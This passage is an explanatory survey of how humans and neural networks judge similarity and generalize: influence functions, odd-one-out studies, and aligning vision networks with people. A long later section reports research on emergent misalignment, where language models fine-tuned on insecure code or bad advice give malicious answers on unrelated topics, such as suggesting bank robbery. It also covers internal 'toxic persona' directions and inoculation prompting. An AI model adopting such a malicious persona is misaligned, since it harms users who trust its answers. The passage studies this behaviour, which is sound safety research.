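A *recursive feature machine* learns such weights without a neural network. It first treats all features equally and fits an ordinary kernel machine to the training cases. It then calculates M from the fitted machine, fits a new kernel machine that uses M to measure distances, and repeats these two steps a few times. Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that these machines pick out features similar to those that fully connected networks learn, and that they predict better than many other methods, including neural networks, on tabular data.

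They also propose that M accounts for how networks learn features. In the networks they examined, the pattern of weights in a layer, WᵀW, closely matched M, the average gradient outer product for that layer's inputs. Algebra guarantees some resemblance. If a network computes f(x) = F(Wx), the chain rule gives M = WᵀCW, where C is the average gradient outer product of F, so M can only contain directions that W already responds to. But C could have made the two patterns very different, so the close match is a real finding, though the correlation doesn't show which produces the other.

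Explicit weights make a model much easier to check, because they show a preference for background over animal before a cow turns up on sand, but seeing the preference doesn't make it correct. In the linear model with the first feature doubled, the new item (2, −1) has a squared distance of 4 from the case (2, 1) and 16 from the case (−2, −1). The trained parameters are 0.4 and 0.2, and using the M they imply changes these squared distances to 0.16 and 2.56. The ratio between them rises from 4 to 16, which strengthens a preference that came only from the choice of units.

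### Which training texts drive an answer

People often want to know which training texts are responsible for a language model's answer. A sum over training cases gives each case's share of the output, but that share isn't the difference the case made. In the linear model, the two cases each contributed 0.3 to the output of 0.6. If we remove either case and train again from zero, the remaining case leads to the same parameters, so the output is still 0.6.

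*Influence functions* address the question of what would have happened if a case had counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique from statistics into modern machine learning. It assumes that training has reached a point where no small change in the parameters lowers the total loss. If a training case z then gets a little extra weight, ε, the best parameters shift by about −ε H⁻¹∇L(z). Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the table of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move away from the best point. The loss on a question q therefore changes by about

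−ε ∇L(q) · H⁻¹∇L(z).

This is again a dot product of two gradients, but H⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the other training cases hardly constrain the parameters. For the linear model, both cases have zero influence because their errors are zero, which agrees with the result of removing either one.

A table H for a model with a billion parameters would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). For smaller models, the most influential texts tended to share words with the answer, while for larger ones they were more often related to it in theme. This suggests that the respects in which texts count as similar become more abstract as models grow. Surprisingly, though, a text's influence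 dropped to almost nothing if its key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the question and answer.

It is unclear how far such rankings can be trusted. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates for neural networks often differ considerably from the effect of removing a case and retraining. They argue that the estimates are closer to the effect of reweighting a case while keeping the model near its present parameters and outputs. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, report poor performance in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this to the approximations to H, uncertainty about whether training has converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not bring a matching change in behaviour.

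The findings about themes and word order are patterns across many texts, so errors in individual scores can undermine them less than they would a claim that a particular document caused a particular answer. One can test such a claim by removing the document and retraining, but this is rarely practical for a large model. The test can also mislead when the collection contains near-copies of the document, because removing any one copy may not change the answer even if the answer depends on at least one being present.

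## Odd-one-out judgments by people and by models

Kernels and influence functions require access to a network's parameters. Researchers can also study what a network treats as similar by giving it the same task as people and comparing the answers. In one such task, a participant is given three objects and decides which two are the most similar, and the third is the odd one out. *VICE* (2022), which presents a method for analysing the answers, uses the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car.

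The odd-one-out task does not require people to rate similarity on a scale. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes this as an advantage, because different people may use the same scale differently.

### What the third object does

An odd-one-out question doesn't specify the respect in which to compare the objects, but the third object usually suggests one. Given a fire engine, a tomato and a grey stapler, the fire engine and the tomato go together because both are red. If a bicycle replaces the stapler, the fire engine goes with the bicycle because both are vehicles. If a lettuce replaces it, the tomato goes with the lettuce because both are food.

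The usual model of these choices gives each object a list of numbers that are never negative, one for each dimension. As *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) explains, the similarity of two objects, s, is the dot product of their lists. The probability that someone pairs objects i and j when the third is k is

P(i,j) = e^(s(i,j)) / (e^(s(i,j)) + e^(s(i,k)) + e^(s(j,k))).

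Suppose the fire engine has 1.5 for redness and 2 for being a vehicle, the tomato has 1.5 for redness and 2 for being food, the bicycle has 2 for being a vehicle, and the lettuce has 2 for being food. All other numbers are zero, including all of the stapler's.

| Third object | Similarity of fire engine and tomato | Highest similarity to the third object | Chance of pairing fire engine and tomato |
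|---|---|---|---|
| Stapler | 2.25 | 0 | 83% |
| Bicycle | 2.25 | 4 | 15% |
| Lettuce | 2.25 | 4 | 15% |

The similarity of the fire engine and the tomato is the same in every row. In this model, the third object changes only the other two similarities that this one is compared with. People may also give redness more weight when a stapler is present, much as Tversky thought they did with politics when comparing countries, but the model cannot represent this.

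Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, define the similarity of two objects as the probability of choosing them as a pair, averaged across many third objects. With the table's three choices of third object, that is about 37% for the fire engine and the tomato. The average still depends on which third objects are included, so it would be lower in a collection with more vehicles and higher in one with more office supplies.

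### 4.7 million choices

The largest collection of odd-one-out judgments comes from THINGS, a database of photographs of everyday objects that Martin Hebart and colleagues assembled. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection contains 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, with one photograph of each.

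Even this is a small sample. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, and people have judged fewer than one in 200 of them. Each pair of objects has appeared together about eight times on average. To estimate a pair's similarity from so few answers, researchers have to assume that a modest number of dimensions underlies all the choices.

A program starts with random numbers for every object and adjusts them so that the pairs people chose become more probable. It also adds a penalty, λ, for large numbers, which pushes most of the numbers to zero. Each object then has only a few properties, so it is easier to interpret a dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. Since no number is negative, two objects can't become similar by both lacking a property. The similarity score therefore resembles Tversky's contrast model with only the shared features.

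*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced this method and found 49 dimensions. Some were kinds of object, and others concerned how objects look or what people use them for. The dimensions predicted people's choices about new combinations of objects. They also predicted people's ratings of how typical an object was of its category, although these ratings were not used in the fitting. Later work has used dimensions such as animals, food, sports and royalty to compare people with networks.

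The number of dimensions depends partly on how the judgments are analyzed, so it is not a fixed property of the human mind. A later version of the method found 66, while Mahner and colleagues, using the method from *VICE*, found 68 in the 4.7 million judgments. A larger λ would have left fewer. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) chooses the number that best predicts answers left out of the fitting. This is a better reason for stopping at a particular number, but the result still depends on the objects and people in the sample.

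The dimensions also depend on what people compare. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applied the same approach to over 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs of materials and found 36 dimensions. One was "repetitive", which matters for fabrics and brickwork but which few people would use to compare a flamingo with a car.

Mahner and colleagues report that their 68 dimensions account for 82.85% of the variation in similarity between the photographs, or 91.20% of the variation that could be explained. The unexplainable variation is noise, which arises because people often disagree about which of the same three objects is the odd one out. This disagreement also limits any model to about 67% accuracy in predicting individual choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

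### A network as a participant

Mahner and colleagues then treated an image network as another participant. They used VGG-16, one of the older networks that had strongly preferred texture in the original cue-conflict test. They showed it 24,102 photographs of the THINGS objects and took its representations just before the final output. For each set of three photographs, they calculated the dot product of each pair's representations and counted the pair with the largest as the network's choice. They fitted 70 dimensions to 20 million such choices.

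Many of these dimensions made sense to people. Twelve volunteers gave them labels such as food, technology, softness, roundness and "green and organic". Two raters then classified each dimension as semantic (about what kind of thing an object is or what people know about it), visual, mixed or unclear. They found 5 of the 68 human dimensions and 6 of VGG-16's 70 unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic and a few were mixed. Visual and mixed dimensions were much more prominent in VGG-16, and the raters found the same pattern in four other networks. An analysis based on text instead of the raters' judgments gave a similar result.

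The similarities derived from the network agreed moderately with those derived from people, with a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pair of human and network dimensions had a correlation of 0.80. But a network dimension can resemble a human one and still cover different things. One seemed to be about animals, which scored highly on it, but cages and mesh did too. Perhaps many of the training images showed animals behind wire. A network with this dimension would pair a hamster with a rabbit and leave out a teapot, as a person would, but it might also pair a hamster with a wire basket.

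Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about the same 1,854 objects from language models and from multimodal models, which can also process images. They fitted 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and found that the objects clustered by meaning much as they do for people. They say the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models' choices were more consistent with people's.

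The clustering is more informative than the number of dimensions. The analysis of the models and the published analysis of human choices both found 66, but that number depends so much on the method that the match isn't itself evidence of likeness. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) also reports that representations taken from language models trained only to predict text can predict human judgments of similarity. People apparently write enough about what things are and what they are for that a program can recover many of the respects they care about without seeing anything.

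### What 162 networks have in common

VGG-16 dates from 2014, and its dimensions may be peculiar to it. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) fitted 50 dimensions to each of 162 vision networks and measured how consistently each of the 8,100 dimensions recurred in the other networks. They asked online participants to label 1,059 representative dimensions.

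Participants judged 78% of the least recurrent dimensions to be neither semantic nor visual, meaning that they could find no pattern. They judged only 4% of the most recurrent dimensions this way, and 80% to be semantic or both semantic and visual. So the dimensions that networks share largely concern what kind of thing a picture shows. Networks with more of these shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgments better.

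This is compatible with the earlier finding that visual properties are prominent in networks, because the dimensions that networks share aren't necessarily the ones that matter most within each network. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the network's similarities. The loss was almost unrelated to how widely the dimension was shared (a correlation of 0.08). Two networks can therefore both have a dimension for animals even though much of the similarity structure in each depends on other dimensions.

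Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how many of its dimensions were shared. Its training task made more difference. Among 25 networks with the same design and training images, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more widely shared dimensions than those trained on simpler image-processing tasks, such as removing noise. This fits the idea that labels help determine the respects in which things are judged similar, though all 25 networks had rather low scores.

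### Retraining networks on human judgments

If a network's similarity judgments differ from people's, researchers can try to correct them with more training. Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in three steps because 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 photographs are too few to retrain a large network directly.

First, they made a "teacher" from a network that had learned to match images with captions. They left the network itself unchanged and multiplied its representations by a table of weights, W, which they fitted to the THINGS judgments. They used *VICE* to estimate the probability of all three answers, instead of using only the answer each person gave, so that the teacher would also learn where people are unsure. A penalty kept W close to a uniform stretching, so that near neighbours would mostly remain so.

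Next, they sorted the photographs in ImageNet into 500 clusters using the teacher's representations. They drew 10 million sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and recorded the teacher's probabilities for each set. Finally, they trained other networks, the "students", to give the same probabilities, penalizing them for moving far from their original parameters.

The teacher's choices matched people's on 61.7% of the THINGS judgments it had not been trained on, which is about 85% of the way from guessing to the ceiling of 66.67%. Multiplying by W can only reweight and combine the numbers already in a representation, so the teacher must have represented most of the respects that people use before it was trained on any human judgments, but weighted them differently.

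To test the student networks, the researchers asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in three kinds of picture triplet. In coarse triplets, all three pictures came from broadly different categories. In fine triplets, all three came from the same category, and in boundary triplets, two belonged together and one did not. The table shows the range of agreement across networks.

| Kind of triplet | One person with the majority of others | Networks before | Networks after |
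|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.92% | 36.09–57.38% | 65.70–68.56% |
| Fine | 65.92% | 46.04–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% |
| Boundary | 89.21% | 70.37–93.67% | up to 93.24% |

Scores on the coarse triplets changed most. The lowest score before retraining was 36.09%, barely better than guessing, and came from a network trained to classify images. That makes sense if training with labels like "iguana" and "broccoli" only requires the network to separate the two, not to place an iguana closer to a fish than to a vegetable. Before retraining, this network placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds; afterwards, it placed them close to other animals.

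Three of the figures for retrained networks are higher than the agreement among people, but this doesn't make the networks' judgments more human than people's. The researchers compared each network with the majority answer. Suppose that on every triplet, three people in five choose the same item and the other two people choose one each of the remaining items. A network that always gives the majority answer scores 100%, while a person agrees with the most common answer among the others 60% of the time on average.

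Retraining also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. On coarse triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and how long people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining and about 0.5 after. Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal models of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They did about as well as the better vision networks had before retraining, and clearly worse than the retrained ones.

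### One labelled example and unfamiliar kinds

Retraining also changed how the networks extended new categories. In one test, a network got a single labelled example of each category and had to classify other images. As with the red triangle, one example gives almost no information about which respects matter. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and image collection, and for one network tested on photographs of pets, it was 2.7 times as high as before.

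Other tests used unfamiliar data. In one set, the training and test images of a category came from different subgroups. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and spaniels and then be tested on greyhounds. All the networks improved on all four versions of this test. They also improved by up to 9.5 percentage points on natural photographs chosen because networks tend to get them wrong.

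The labels for flower species and breeds of pet did not come from odd-one-out judgments, so these results measure more than agreement with people's sense of similarity. They suggest that the respects in which people compare things are often good ones for predicting other categories that people care about. This is only a tendency, since eight combinations didn't improve.

### Rare objects in a large average

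A single agreement score can hide large differences on unusual items. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that networks captured the human dimensions for food and animals well but did much worse on those for sports and royal objects.

Random triplets make such gaps easy to miss. Suppose 20 of the 1,854 objects are sports equipment. Only about 3% of random triplets will include any of them. If a network agrees with people 62% of the time in general but only guesses on those triplets, its overall score falls by less than one percentage point. Someone sorting photographs of hockey sticks and shin guards, though, would notice the problem immediately.

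The remedy is to report agreement separately for different kinds of object, or to choose triplets that put the doubtful ones together, rather than to test more networks or more triplets of the same kind. The tests of coarse, fine and boundary triplets do this for levels of category. They revealed a weakness in comparing broad categories, which high scores on boundary triplets would have hidden. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize comparisons between networks, and break the overall score down into the individual concepts on which two networks agree.

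### Measures with weights of their own

The scores also depend on some weighting of respects. A common method, *representational similarity analysis*, calculates the distances between all pairs of pictures for a person and for a network, then correlates the two sets of distances. In an invented example, four pictures show a red bird, a green bird, a red car and a green car. Both the person and the network represent colour and kind perfectly, but the person gives kind four times as much weight as colour, and the network does the reverse.

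| The two pictures differ in | Squared distance for the person | Squared distance for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 4 |
| Kind only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The correlation between these distances is −0.04, so the two representations seem to have nothing in common. Ranking the distances first, as many researchers do, raises the correlation to 0.5. Linear regression, another common method, predicts the person's representation from the network's with the best possible weights. Here the prediction would be perfect, because stretching one axis and shrinking the other turns one representation into the other.

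Shown a red bird, a green bird and a red car, the person would leave out the car and the network would leave out the green bird. Neither answer is a mistake. Regression tests whether the network has the information, and the correlation of distances tests whether the network also gives that information the same weight as the person does. The weighting matters more for predicting how the network will extend a category from a few examples.

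The choice of pictures matters just as much. If all the birds and cars are red, the pictures differ only in kind, and the correlation is 1. Mahner, Roth and colleagues point out that features which vary little across a set of images contribute little to the distances, so the comparison emphasizes the features that do vary. THINGS covers a wide range of everyday objects, which is sensible for studying them, but it makes the difference between a vehicle and a vegetable count for far more than the difference between two vegetables.

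A high similarity score can also depend on very few respects. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that researchers could reduce networks to fewer than ten widely shared dimensions with little effect on the networks' measured similarity to the human brain. The score would therefore be a poor measure of whether the remaining dimensions were human-like.

Researchers must also decide which layer of a network to compare with people. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that agreement with people was highest in the last layer of every convolutional network it tested, but in the middle layers of vision transformers trained on images with captions. *MAME* found strong agreement between people and networks on high-level features and poor agreement on low-level ones. A result attributed to a whole network may therefore apply to only one stage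 of its processing.

### Whose odd one out is correct

Many people shown a whale, a shark and a cow would probably pick the cow as the odd one out. A network retrained on the majority's answers could therefore learn the mistake of grouping whales with fish, even as its measured agreement with people increased. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is full of flaws and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

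For Chinese classifiers and similar categories, though, agreement is almost the only standard. It is also the right standard for a program that searches a photo library for pictures its users will find similar, regardless of how a zoologist would classify what they show.

Even then, the data record what people chose without any purpose in mind. If the four bags at the airport had been in the database, some participants might have paired them by weight and others by destination. The fitted probabilities would reflect that split, and a network trained on them would learn to divide its probability between the two pairings. But a 50-50 split would look the same whether every participant was undecided or half were thinking like pilots, who care about weight, and half like passengers, who care about destination.

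## Language models trained on narrow sets of examples

A set of training examples, like a record of odd-one-out choices, doesn't show what the people who supplied it had in mind. Developers of language models face this problem when they adapt a model to one job. A language model is a neural network that learns from an enormous collection of writing to predict how a text continues. To *fine-tune* it, developers train it further on a small set of requests paired with responses, using gradient descent to make those responses more probable.

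Training examples on one narrow subject share many features. They may give a model no reason to prefer one shared feature to another, just as the CoinRun levels gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand end. Researchers can find out which features the model has picked up by asking it about other subjects.

### Old bird names and flawed code

In *Weird Generalization* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names of birds. According to Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), the model took on a nineteenth-century persona, even outside the subject of birds. The training examples could be described as outdated bird names or as things a naturalist of the 1800s might have written. A question like "What year is it?" distinguishes the two descriptions, because a model that had learned only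 to use old names for birds would still give the present year.

Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model in the original study gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better estimate of how common the effect was.

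The study also had two controls, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes.

| Responses in the training set | Contain security flaws | Requested for teaching | Broad misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | yes | no | yes |
| Secure code | no | no | no |
| Insecure code for a lesson | yes | yes | no |

The first and third sets both train a model to write flawed code, but they differ in whether the user wanted the flaw. The lesson the model applied to other subjects therefore seems to have been closer to "harm people who trust you" than to "write bad code".

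Not every study has reproduced the result in the third row. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a 2025 study of openly available models in which the model trained on code for lessons misbehaved significantly more often than the original model. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, neither kind of insecure code consistently led to more misbehaviour than the other.

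### Which examples and which models

Training on wrong advice also has this effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the flawed-code result at OpenAI and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Every set of wrong advice produced more misbehaviour than the code did. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

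The examples don't have to be harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This training also led to some malicious answers on other subjects, while training on a matching set of popular tastes did not.

Models vary a great deal, however. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but among 12 openly available models only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Size can't be the whole explanation, since other researchers have produced broad misbehaviour in models of about 30 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open models on several training sets and found that they ranged from highly susceptible to almost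 immune. One of the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed.

### Why the broad reading wins

One proposed explanation, *persona selection*, is that fine-tuning makes a model write like the sort of author who would have produced the examples. A calculation with invented numbers shows why weighing up possible authors would favour a broad reading, though gradient descent doesn't literally do this. Suppose a text has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming from the nineteenth century, and a 1 in a million chance of coming from a modern eccentric who insists on old bird names. Both would use an old name every time, while an ordinary modern author would do so one time in ten.

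After six old names, a nineteenth-century author is about 1,000 times as likely as an ordinary modern one. The nineteenth-century author is also still 1,000 times as likely as the eccentric, and would be after 6,000 names, because the two predict the names equally well. The examples rule out the ordinary modern author, but the nineteenth-century author is more likely than the eccentric only because of what the model had already learned about authors.

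The same reasoning applies to the code requested for lessons. A well-meaning programmer would rarely add a flaw to someone's program without telling them, but would willingly write one for a teacher who asked. It is less obvious why liking out-of-tune recorders should suggest a malicious author.

Another explanation is that the narrow solution is harder to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misbehaviour is easier to induce than misbehaviour confined to the training task. That would make sense, because a confined solution needs a condition such as "only when writing code". If every training example is about code, the condition never makes a response more accurate, so nothing in the training set pushes the model to learn it.

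In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the narrow and the broad behaviour go together. They fine-tuned five models in many different ways, for example on unsafe medical advice, and recorded how often each gave unsafe answers about medicine and about other subjects, such as home repairs. They converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. For each pair of subjects, the converted rates then lay close to a straight line,

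converted rate outside training ≈ α + β × (converted rate inside training).

With invented values of −2 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 50% of the time gives unsafe answers about repairs 2% of the time. When the medical rate is 84%, the repair rate is 7%, and when the medical rate is 98%, the repair rate is 16%. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the line instead of off it.

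A line like this may help explain why Schreiber and Goldstein found that broad misbehaviour appears late in training. On average, their affected models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task at the last checkpoint before the misbehaviour became statistically detectable. On the invented line, most of the rise outside medicine also comes after the model has largely learned to give bad medical advice. Stopping early can therefore avoid much of the broad effect while sacrificing only a modest amount of task learning, even if it doesn't separate the broad effect from the task.

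Training only part of a network separates unsafe answers from flattery more clearly. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers, the lines for unsafe answers were flatter than when they trained only the first three (for medicine and home repairs, β was 0.37 instead of 0.63). But models that learned to flatter users about law flattered them about as often on other subjects, whichever layers were trained.

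### A few internal directions

Wang and colleagues looked for the change inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that breaks a representation down into a few active directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most, and tested each by adding it to the model's representations or subtracting it. Ten directions had a strong effect. Adding the strongest, which they call a "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it largely suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

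They had derived the directions from the kind of text GPT-4o learned from before any fine-tuning. This supports the idea that the bad advice strengthened something the model already represented. It also gives the persona explanation more content than a comparison with imaginary authors does.

Different narrow training sets may strengthen different things. Li and colleagues extracted a direction for misbehaviour from each of several fine-tuned models and scored the angles between them, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In one family of models, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice scored 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its rate of misbehaviour from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

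### One added line

If a request for a lesson can change what a model learns from flawed code, other additions might too. Tan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems, with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered questions about other subjects in Spanish and capitals too.

The researchers trained the model again on the same answers, but put the line "You always speak in Spanish." before each problem. When they removed the line after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. A line about capitals had the opposite effect. By changing only this line, the researchers could choose which of the two features the model carried over.

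They call this *inoculation prompting*, and think it works because the added line makes the feature less surprising. Suppose the line raises the model's probability of answering in Spanish from 0.01 to 0.9. The push towards Spanish then shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1, as it does for a label that a network has already learned, so the model has little left to learn about Spanish in general.

A further experiment supports this. The researchers first taught a smaller model to answer in capitals after "You are Alice." and in Spanish after "You are Bob." Lines that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

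The method also works when models are trained on insecure code. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misbehaviour afterwards, and so did adding that the code often had subtle errors. A very similar line that did not mention errors had no effect. Another team's paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that the instructions that best bring out the unwanted behaviour before training tend to work best when used during training.

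*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) later reported that such lines often fail to bring out the behaviour they name, perhaps because the original model refuses harmful requests. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the method made two of six models more willing to misbehave when explicitly asked to. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misbehaviour from inoculated models with certain instructions. The added line seems to affect when a model uses a feature more than whether the model has learned it.

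Even the format of the examples matters. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as small programs, and insecure code as advice. The code versions caused about half as much broad misbehaviour as the advice versions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found that both the misbehaviour and its reversal depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### Examples in the prompt

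People can also give a language model examples without training it, by writing them in the prompt before the question. The parameters then stay the same, and the examples have no effect on later conversations.

Researchers once thought that models generalized better from examples in a prompt than from fine-tuning, but earlier comparisons had used models of different sizes. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same models and the same number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models could generalize well to unfamiliar material. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) found that models given the same information by either method often generalized more flexibly from the prompt, though there were exceptions. Fine-tuning also improved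 when the training data included conclusions that a model had drawn from examples in a prompt.

The advantage depends on the test. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with known grammars. On new strings from the same language, most models did better with fine-tuning, and only a few did nearly as well with the examples in the prompt.

Examples in a prompt can also cause broad misbehaviour, but perhaps less readily. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt led to misbehaviour at rates of 2–17%, while insecure code had no effect.

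### Distance from the training examples

The claim that models extend what they learned to similar cases fits all these results, but it would also have fit if the bird model had given the present year. As with people's feature weights, we can use the claim to make predictions only if we measure similarity before seeing the answers.

Li and colleagues collected 822 questions that a model could answer maliciously, and recorded how the model represented each question and each training prompt before fine-tuning. They then measured the distance from each question to the average of the training prompts, as a prototype account would. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the average drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training set, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

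This is a real prediction, but the reported correlation somewhat overstates its strength. The researchers grouped the questions by distance and correlated the group averages, which smooths out differences among individual questions. They also reported the layer that gave the best result. For every training set except insecure code, the closer questions also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for malicious answers.

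They also compared fine-tuning on insecure code with two ways of using the prompt, averaged over four models and a broader set of questions.

| Source of the misbehaviour | Average malice score (0–100) | Correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Instruction to act maliciously | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight malicious answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

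Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't simply give a model a general malicious persona, since the effect of fine-tuning depends on the question in a way that the effect of the instruction doesn't. The last row is weaker evidence about similarity. The eight examples were malicious answers to general questions, but Li and colleagues apparently still measured distances from the insecure code. A fair test would measure them from the eight examples.

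Distance no longer predicted the malice score when the researchers reworded questions without changing their meaning. Adding a few random words or word fragments to the end of a question could move the score by more than 50 points, yet its correlation with distance stayed between −0.23 and 0.07. The researchers got correlations from 0.33 to 0.75 by using a direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's malice scores. But fitting the direction this way means learning the relevant respects from the model's behaviour, much as Nosofsky estimated people's feature weights from their sorting. The direction can be used to predict answers to further questions, but not the effects of the training in advance.

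The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's state when it begins, so the examples and a general notion of distance aren't enough to determine it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

People's sense of similarity is a poor substitute for such measurements. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read fine-tuning sets and predict which behaviour each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was right in 86%. Much of the behaviour that surprises people can therefore be predicted from the examples.

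Distance also predicts only how strongly the training will affect a model's answer to a question, not how the answer will change. Even if "What year is it?" were very close to the old bird names, no one could tell from the distance whether to expect a date in the 1800s or the name of a bird.
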